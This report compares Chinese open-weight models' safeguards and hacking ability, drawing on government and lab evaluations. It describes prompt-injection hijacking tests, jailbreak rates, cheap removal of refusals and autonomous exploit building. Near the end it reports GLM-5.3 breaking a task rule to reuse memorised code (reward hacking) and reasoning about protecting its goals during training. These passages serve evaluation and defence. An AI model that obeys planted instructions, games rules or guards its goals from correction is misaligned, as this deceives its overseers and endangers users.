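The US government had an interest in this result. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But NIST based both headline comparisons on the DeepSeek model that did best, which made DeepSeek look better than the other two models would have. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested.

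### Trying to hijack GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on HijackEval, its own private benchmark. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and CAISI can plant attacks in any of them. The benchmark pairs each of four malicious tasks with each of three routes of attack, for twelve combinations. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on every model and kept the one that worked best on that model, as a real attacker would.

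CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best attack and another to measure its success rate, so that luck would not inflate the result. Suppose 31 attacks each work 10% of the time, and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. If the results are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one attack will succeed in five or more scenarios. The tester would then report a success rate of at least 25% for an attack whose true rate is 10%. Testing the chosen attack again on new scenarios removes this error.

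None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI concluded that it is probably more robust than other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model. The true hijacking rate could still be above zero, since even 100 failed attempts would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Because the attacks are public, developers can also train a model to recognise them.

CAISI therefore also used automated red-teaming, in which a program writes an attack, tries it on the model and uses the result to look for a stronger one. It ran this search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test is a better guide to how the model would do against a determined attacker, but it covered only one of the twelve combinations of malicious task and attack route.

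A later test found GLM-5.2 much easier to hijack. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a new family of open models, a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi gave the same 311 agent tasks to GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the team's own K2-Horizon. In 40 of the tasks, the user made a harmless request and the attack was in a web page, a file or a tool's output. GPT-4o read the full record of each attempt and rated the harm from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 meant usable but incomplete progress towards the attacker's goal, and 3 meant the agent had substantially achieved it.

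| Tasks | Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 openly malicious requests | Refused completely | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| 194 openly malicious requests | Harm rated below 2 | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| 40 hijacking attempts | Harm rated below 2 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| All 254 malicious tasks | Harm rated below 2 | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
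| 57 harmless tasks | Completed | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

The 254 malicious tasks also include 20 in which the user worked towards harm over several messages. The team warns against ranking the models on those 20.

GLM-5.2 came first, as it had among the open-weight models in CAISI's tests. The team ranked a competitor above its own model, so bias in its own favour is unlikely to explain the result. Assuming the tasks are independent, GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash across all malicious tasks is about three times its standard error. Its lead over Kimi K3 is only one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also completed fewer harmless tasks than the others, so some of its safer results may come from failing at tasks rather than declining them.

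But GLM-5.2 still made usable progress for the attacker in 18 of the 40 hijacking tasks, while CAISI's public attacks never succeeded. CAISI used office data and gave its attackers four goals. The Abu Dhabi team drew its tasks from several published benchmarks and also let the agents write code, browse websites and control a computer. With only 40 tasks and one attempt at each, the 45% failure rate is imprecise, but it is far too high for the true rate to be near zero. An airline could reasonably prefer GLM-5.2 to the other Chinese models for an agent that reads email, but the agent may still follow instructions in what it reads.

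### Malicious questions and unlabelled work

In CAISI's tests of whether models would help with hacking, GLM-5.2's results were almost opposite depending on how the request was framed. CAISI first sent the model 30 single messages about planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading defences. Each message stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers and a request is hard to judge without a stated purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, chosen separately for each model.

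CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task supplies a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model has up to 300 messages to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI counted the messages before the model refused or a filter stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

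CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when the request is not overtly malicious. However, one test is a question and the other is a long technical job for an agent, so the change in format could also explain why the refusals disappeared. Giving the model the same job with and without a stated malicious purpose would separate the two explanations.

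The Abu Dhabi results suggest that format is only part of the explanation. GLM-5.2 completely refused 71.6% of openly malicious requests when working as an agent, so it does not stop refusing just because it has tools. Refusals fell sharply when the harm was in the action rather than the words. K2-Horizon refused only 23.1% of tasks that involved running malicious code, and the team found that all four models did about equally badly on them. The team described its own model's weakness as "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the vocabulary of attacks rather than to what an action does or who authorised it.

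Training a model to refuse in conversation may therefore give limited protection once the model can act. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96% of a set of harmful chat requests about people and institutions in the United Arab Emirates. As agents, they completely refused 69.6% and 58.8% of openly malicious requests, respectively. The chat and agent tasks covered different subjects, so the size of the drop is weak evidence. However, the team also found that its own model's refusals carried over only partly from chat to tools.

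SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate research and attacks. The hacking result agrees with CAISI's results on exploit tasks. It would contradict CAISI's results on 30 malicious questions only if SaferAI's tasks had also stated a malicious purpose. The biology result agrees less closely with CAISI's. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than American models, but less often than the other Chinese models it tested, which implies at least some refusals.

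Refusing every unlabelled hacking task would also hinder legitimate security work. Security teams build exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous and whether a patch works. Hugging Face ran into such refusals when it investigated the attack on its systems. GLM-5.2 will build exploits, which helps attackers as well as defenders in that position, and it is often impossible to tell from the text of a request which of them sent it.

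### Compliance, detail and accuracy

CAISI measured compliance and detail separately, because a model can agree to a harmful request without giving useful help. Another model judged whether each answer fully complied with the request. To measure detail, CAISI wrote a list of relevant keywords for each question and counted how many appeared in the answer.

A request for a bread recipe shows the difference. "Mix the ingredients and bake" complies but has almost no detail. A recipe that lists flour, water, yeast and salt, then tells the cook to bake for five minutes, is detailed but wrong. A keyword count would score it highly, and only someone who knew about baking or tried the recipe would find the mistake.

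On the malicious hacking questions, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A test that counted only refusals could therefore record a successful jailbreak even though the attacker received a vaguer answer. On the sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models. This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is more willing to discuss the subject, but CAISI did not grade the accuracy of the answers, so the result cannot show how much they would help someone with bad intentions.

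Accuracy is easier to measure on exploit tasks because the tester can run the exploit. On the full set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible stages of exploitation, about half the score of GPT-5.5 with its outside filters off. GLM-5.2 did not refuse this work, but it was only moderately good at it. A more capable successor would be more dangerous even with the same refusal training and refusal rate.

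The Abu Dhabi team's harm ratings combine willingness with usefulness. An agent that agrees to a malicious task but produces only general remarks receives a 1, which the team counts as safe. This scoring suits a company that cares about the outcome, but it doesn't distinguish refusal from incompetence. The team noticed this with its smallest model, which scored high on safety in malicious browser tasks, probably in part because it could not operate the websites.

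### Downloaded weights against filtered services

CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no filters. It ran the American models as the public receives them, with the developers' filters on. Those filters could include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for requests about particular dangerous subjects.

This comparison is fair for a company choosing between an unfiltered download and an American service. It also shows what a malicious user can get from each by prompting alone. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

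The comparison cannot show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than Anthropic or OpenAI did, because a low rate for the American models might come from the weights, the filters or both. CAISI could have separated the two effects by reporting safeguard results for the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used in its capability tests, which had the outside filters disabled, but it did not. It also did not test GLM-5.2 with the kind of filter a careful host would add.

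The same problem affects the 2025 tests. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, so the results reflect the models themselves. That can be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but not of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights only their developers and approved partners can run. NIST's announcement gives one combined jailbreak rate for the American models, so it omits the rate for gpt-oss, the most comparable model.

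DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), help to fill the gap. The company tested R1 with and without its risk-control system, a filter that checks for dangerous content. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the original questions and 85.9% of the jailbroken ones, not far from the 94% that CAISI measured on the updated model. With their filters, R1 and OpenAI's o1 both rejected roughly 80% or more of the jailbroken questions. DeepSeek attributes the worse results of open models to the missing filter and advises anyone who hosts an open model to add a comparable one.

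That explanation suits DeepSeek because it shifts part of the responsibility to the host, but it is incomplete. Without a filter, DeepSeek's older V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbroken questions, less than half R1's rate. R1 was also unfiltered, so the difference must come from the weights.

Tests of other models gave similar results. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 7.5% of 120 harmful prompts and none of 96 jailbreak prompts. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, had rates of 7.5% and 2.1%. An open-weight model can therefore refuse about as reliably as a closed one, at least on these prompts. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports near-zero rates for Anthropic's Claude models even under attack, but rates that differed widely between two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2.

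| Source | Model | Harmful answers without a jailbreak | Harmful answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | R1-0528 | Not given | 94% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | V3.1 | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |
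| *ForesightSafety Bench* | V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |

R1-0528 appears twice in the table, with jailbreak rates of 94% and 39.6%. A jailbreak rate depends on the attack and the questions as much as on the model, and testers differ in what they count as a harmful answer, so the table is useful mainly for comparing models within one source. In one such comparison, V3.2 is much safer than V3.2-Speciale, although both come from the same developer. A company that has tested one cannot assume the results apply to the other.

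Services with filters can also be jailbroken. In DeepSeek's tests, jailbreaks reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of safe answers by 33.8%. DeepSeek wrote those jailbreaks and was testing a competitor, so the exact figure is best read with some caution.

### A Chinese laboratory's smaller gap

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, found hardly any difference in safety between open and closed models on text. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that runs more than 20 safety benchmarks and reports results for 14 language models. Closed models averaged a safety rate of 72.6% and open models 71.6%.

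This contradicts CAISI less than it seems to. Two of the text benchmarks, HaluEval and MedHallu, concern false statements, so the average partly measures factual reliability. A model that refuses every malicious request could still lose points for a medical error. The groups also mix nationalities, since the closed group includes Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and the open group includes American models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The one-point difference is therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese models are less safe than American ones.

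The rankings of individual models are closer to CAISI's. Claude was in the top tier, with scores above 77%, and DeepSeek was in the third, between 71% and 74%. But Alibaba's Qwen3 shared the top tier with Claude, and Google's Gemini Flash was in the bottom tier with Kimi. Zhang and colleagues put their own laboratory's InternLM3 in the third tier, so they do not seem to have favoured it. GLM-4.5-Air, an earlier and smaller relative of GLM-5.2, scored only 66.4%. The gap between closed and open models was wider among those that also read images, where closed models scored 60.0% and open models 54.5%.

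An average can also hide a serious weakness. On a separate set of nine tests for severe risks, Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest overall score, 74.9%, but its safety rate on the manipulation test was 1.1%, tied for the lowest. DeepSeek-R1 came first on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and last on two other tests.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmless requests. Doubao accepted all of them but refused only 36% of the harmful ones. InternLM3 refused 81% of the harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. Both errors matter to the airline, whose passengers may mention bombs, knives or drugs when they ask what they can pack.

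## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: cyber capability and removable safeguards

GLM-5.2 complied with requests to build exploits, but in CAISI's tests it scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 at building them. Two stronger Chinese models followed within two months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far worse than the best American models. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of that ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 openly, so anyone can download it and remove its refusals.

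### Single flaws and whole networks

Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability in two main ways. They give it one well-defined task, such as exploiting a particular flaw, or they have it break into a simulated company network and move through it.

ExploitBench, which CAISI also used on GLM-5.2, consists of single tasks based on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all dating from after 2023. The model sends its code to a grading tool, which runs it and records how far the attack gets. At the lowest stages, the code reaches the faulty part of V8 and makes it crash. At higher stages, it reads and changes memory that should be out of reach, and then controls which instruction the program carries out next. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the program runs whatever code the attacker chooses. An exploit that reaches this stage counts as a full exploit and earns all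 16 points for the task.

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can score 30% by getting part of the way on every flaw without completing an attack. Interpreting the results therefore requires both the average score and the number of full exploits.

The main network test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or "cyber range" in UK AISI's terms, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model must complete the steps in order, so if it gets stuck on one, it can't reach the rest. It starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

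Small differences in reliability add up over a long chain. If a model succeeded at every step with the same probability q, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing the attack would be

q^32

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 93% to 99% would raise the share of attacks it finishes from about one in ten to nearly three in four. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement on each step can make completed attacks common rather than rare.

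A real company's network should be harder to attack than The Last Ones. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers made sure it could be completed.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They switched off the American developers' external filters to measure the full capabilities of those developers' models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench.

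| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on both tests but never produced a full exploit. Its result of zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, still far below the American models' rate of about half.

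The institutes concluded from the one complete attack on the network that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who made seven independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, though, each failed attempt could alert the company.

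The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not describe the obstacle, but the weights were not yet public, so the institutes presumably depended on servers that someone else controlled. K3's place on CAISI's scale of cyber ability (an IRT scale, like the one for V4 Pro) is therefore based only on ExploitBench. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, and K3's has a wider confidence interval. ExploitBench would not detect, for example, that a model that is poor at exploiting one browser engine might be better at attacking websites.

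The safeguard result is less ambiguous. Nothing stopped K3 from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network, so it behaved as GLM-5.2 had.

K3 is surprisingly weak at hacking for a model that did so well on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, as a White House adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would include few good answers to them. This explanation fits the scores, but the joint test did not examine how Moonshot trained K3. GLM-5.3 points to the simpler possibility that K3 had too little training on this kind of work.

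### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and meanwhile gave only selected security partners access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

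Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking.

Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.ai had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and an attacker has no reason to add the rest. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

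GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished one. Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and writes that it grew faster than expected. The size of the gain may have surprised Z.ai, but Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

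The improvement was much larger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on that test by less than a percentage point, which could be chance. On ExploitBench, the score more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. The figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in Z.ai's table exactly match those from the joint British and American test, so Z.ai may have copied them. If it did, part of the apparent improvement could come from a difference in set-up.

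If post-training alone can double a model's score, a published base model may be able to do more than its first tests show. Others could train it further in the same way, although few attackers would have Z.ai's staff and computers.

### Why 54.4% and 50 out of 410 measure different things

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, a team at Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference, so the two models may be equally good at this task.

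Z.ai's 54.4% does not conflict with Anthropic's 12%, because the two figures were scored differently. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 partial credit for each stage it reached in any of three "revisions" of a task, which were apparently repeated attempts. Anthropic's figure is the share of all attempts in which the model produced a complete exploit. The 410 attempts would work out to ten at each of the 41 flaws.

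Suppose a model makes three attempts at one flaw. The first earns 6 of the 16 points. The second earns 5, including 3 for things the first also achieved. The third earns none.

- Z.ai's method merges the attempts and gives 8 points, or 50%.
- Taking the best attempt gives 6 points, or 38%.
- Averaging the attempts gives 3.7 points, or 23%.
- Counting full exploits gives none out of three.

Testers in three countries have published figures for GLM-5.3. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), gives the figures from CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

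| Tester | Attempts per flaw | What counts | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 3 | Every stage reached in any attempt | 54.4% of points |
| CAISI | 3 | The best attempt | About 61% of points |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 1 | The only attempt | 52.1% of points |
| Anthropic | 10 | Full exploits, over all attempts | 12% of attempts |

For the same set of attempts, Z.ai's method can never give a lower score than CAISI's. CAISI's result was still higher, so the results must have differed because of set-up or by chance, and Z.ai does not seem to have exaggerated. The Japanese and American rates of full exploits also agree reasonably well. GLM-5.3 completed 7 of 41 (17%) in the Japanese test, which is compatible with the American figure of 12% given so few tasks.

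Anthropic's total doesn't show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. The model would get 50 successes whether it exploited five flaws on every attempt or 25 flaws on one attempt in five. An attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second, because the model would eventually exploit almost any of the 25.

### How a test can miss the ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute at first missed GLM-5.3's cyber capability. Its results for GLM-5.2 had led it to report on 2 October that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it then tested GLM-5.3, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

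The reason was in the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, so any exploit it had written scored no points. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its exchanges. The institute changed three settings that controlled whether the model reasoned and whether it could see its earlier reasoning at the next step. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it could not tell which one had mattered.

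Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 points in the earlier round, and the institute did not retest it with the new settings. GLM-5.3's lead is still unlikely to be an artefact of those settings, because it reached at least the third of the five stages on 31 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2.

A government that relied on the first run would have classed GLM-5.3 as weaker than its predecessor. The institute now warns that a model may have abilities that a particular test did not reveal, especially when attackers can freely change the model's tools and instructions.

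### Remembered answers and new flaws

ExploitBench can also overstate a model's ability because it tests known vulnerabilities, and descriptions, fixes and even working exploits for them may be in the training data. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its attacks or reproduced them from its training data.

In one test, the AI security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular reviewed the successful runs and found that recalling the original code had helped the model in about 80% of them. The model could compare the altered program with the version it remembered. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

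Epoch AI ran a test in which memory should help less. Open-source projects often publish the fix for a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would have had to click only once. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

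The Firefox test is stronger evidence of practical danger than the ExploitBench score. ExploitBench runs V8 outside a browser, without the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of a computer, so a full exploit there is not enough to take over someone's machine. The Firefox test used a complete browser, but under controlled conditions, and the model started from a fix that revealed where to look.

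Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to other machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. It never completed the other ten, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trails the leading models.

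### Four to seven months

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, though it had not yet tested Kimi K3. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The July estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on 70 single tasks and on cyber ranges.

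The single tasks include finding flaws, analysing programs without their source code, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest require some technical background, and the hardest would usually require someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

| Open-weight model | Source | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Single tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
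| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Its cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Single tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Full exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Index of cyber benchmarks | Not named | 6 to 7 months |

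UK AISI's headline range slightly understates how far V4 Pro lags behind closed models. On The Last Ones network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. Both Chinese models lagged further on the network than on single tasks. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular's results fit the same pattern. GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3, was the first closed model Irregular had seen make similar progress through its scenarios.

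Epoch AI's October estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is at the high end of UK AISI's range of four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare it with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that they counted back from October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for nearly two months by then, so its lag at release would have been about five months, well within UK AISI's range.

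It is also unclear whether Chinese models are further behind at hacking than at other work. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability in early 2026 was four months, but its stricter rule gave six months, nearly the same as its figure for hacking.

UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, that period lasted less than five months. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the fix and every user has to install it.

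### Removing the refusals

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can respond to misuse by adding a filter, suspending the accounts responsible or withdrawing the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them.

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't cost much. In one case described in a report from the US House of Representatives, the share of harmful requests that a model refused fell from about 95% to between 3 and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. Few companies could train a large model from scratch, but a small criminal group could afford to remove the safeguards from one. Only one person has to do it, because the altered weights can be copied like the originals. Unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating at the end of September, according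 to an AI-written summary on the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). This is a weak source, but the claim is plausible given how little the removal costs.

An attacker may not need to alter GLM-5.3's weights to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the closed models may have had filters around them, so the result shows what options an attacker has, but not how well Claude's weights alone would resist.

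V4 Pro's safeguards were little more effective in UK AISI's tests. The model occasionally refused an individual task, and the testers responded by repeating the request a few times.

### What this means for a host and for everyone else

If someone removes the refusals from their copy of GLM-5.3, the copy on an airline's servers still refuses the same requests as before. But a customer may get past those refusals with a well-chosen prompt, so the airline still needs its own filters. It should also check that it has downloaded Z.ai's original files, not an altered version.

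An agent's hacking ability matters even if every customer is honest. GLM-5.2 followed planted instructions in some tests. If GLM-5.3 does the same, an attacker who hijacks it can use its hacking ability from inside the airline's network. A model that sorts email doesn't need to run code or reach other machines, so the airline can block it from doing either.

Irregular expressly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, reproducing code word for word and using it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model breaks the rules of a task to get a good score. A host that checked only whether the answers were correct would have missed it. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises monitoring the model's reasoning and actions as well as its results, and testing how reliably it obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom.

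Reading the reasoning can also reveal unexpected behaviour. In October, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour during training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo worries that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. The finding matters little for now to an airline that runs the model unchanged, because answering passengers does not alter the weights. It matters more to a company that fine-tunes the model, because a model that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed may behave differently afterwards.

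Avoiding Chinese models doesn't protect anyone from attackers who use them. Even if the airline chose a closed American model, or no model at all, a criminal could still use GLM-5.3 to attack its booking system. The airline's best protection is to do ordinary security work faster. Speed matters because, as Epoch AI's Firefox test shows, attackers can now use a published fix as the starting point for an automated attack.

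Security teams don't have time to fix every flaw, so they usually set priorities by how severe a flaw is, whether anyone is known to have exploited it and how likely an attack seems. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes also considering whether an open-weight model has exploited the flaw in a test. The idea is sensible, but as 日本時事新聞 notes, the institute has not tested whether it helps teams set better priorities. It also warns against delaying a fix just because no model has yet succeeded.

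Attacks with these models are also cheap to attempt. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro gets less far than Opus. The Japanese institute spent an estimated $16.57 per flaw on its ExploitBench test of GLM-5.3. These are prices for a developer's API, where the developer could notice the misuse, whereas no provider monitors someone who runs the weights privately.

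The security researcher Joshua Saxe considers that privacy the main danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single difficult task holds cybercrime back, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change it more than a brilliant, supervised one. He imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents that carry out most of an attack between their check-ins. On this view, the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 matter less than the fact that GLM-5.2 was already good enough and available to anyone.

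### How worried to be

Not everyone accepts that these models are an emergency. Nathan Lambert objected to how people were discussing the subject in an October 2026 reply, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert co-wrote the survey of open models that took CAISI's V4 Pro results as a sign of a widening gap.

Some of the loudest warnings have come from companies that could benefit commercially from them. Anthropic sells closed models, and a business customer who decides that GLM-5.3 is dangerous may buy Claude instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned against open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. But the evidence that GLM-5.3 can build exploits does not depend on either company. CAISI and the Japanese institute measured much the same ability, and Z.ai advertised it. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason for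 caution about its claim that the model came "without meaningful safeguards", although Irregular independently found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems after American models had declined. A defender in that position may also not want to send evidence of a breach to another company. Axios reports that Z.ai opened a disclosure site on the day it announced GLM-5.3. The site credits the company's models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, and rates over 1,000 as critical or high in severity. These are the company's own figures, and the number of flaws found matters less than the number fixed. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

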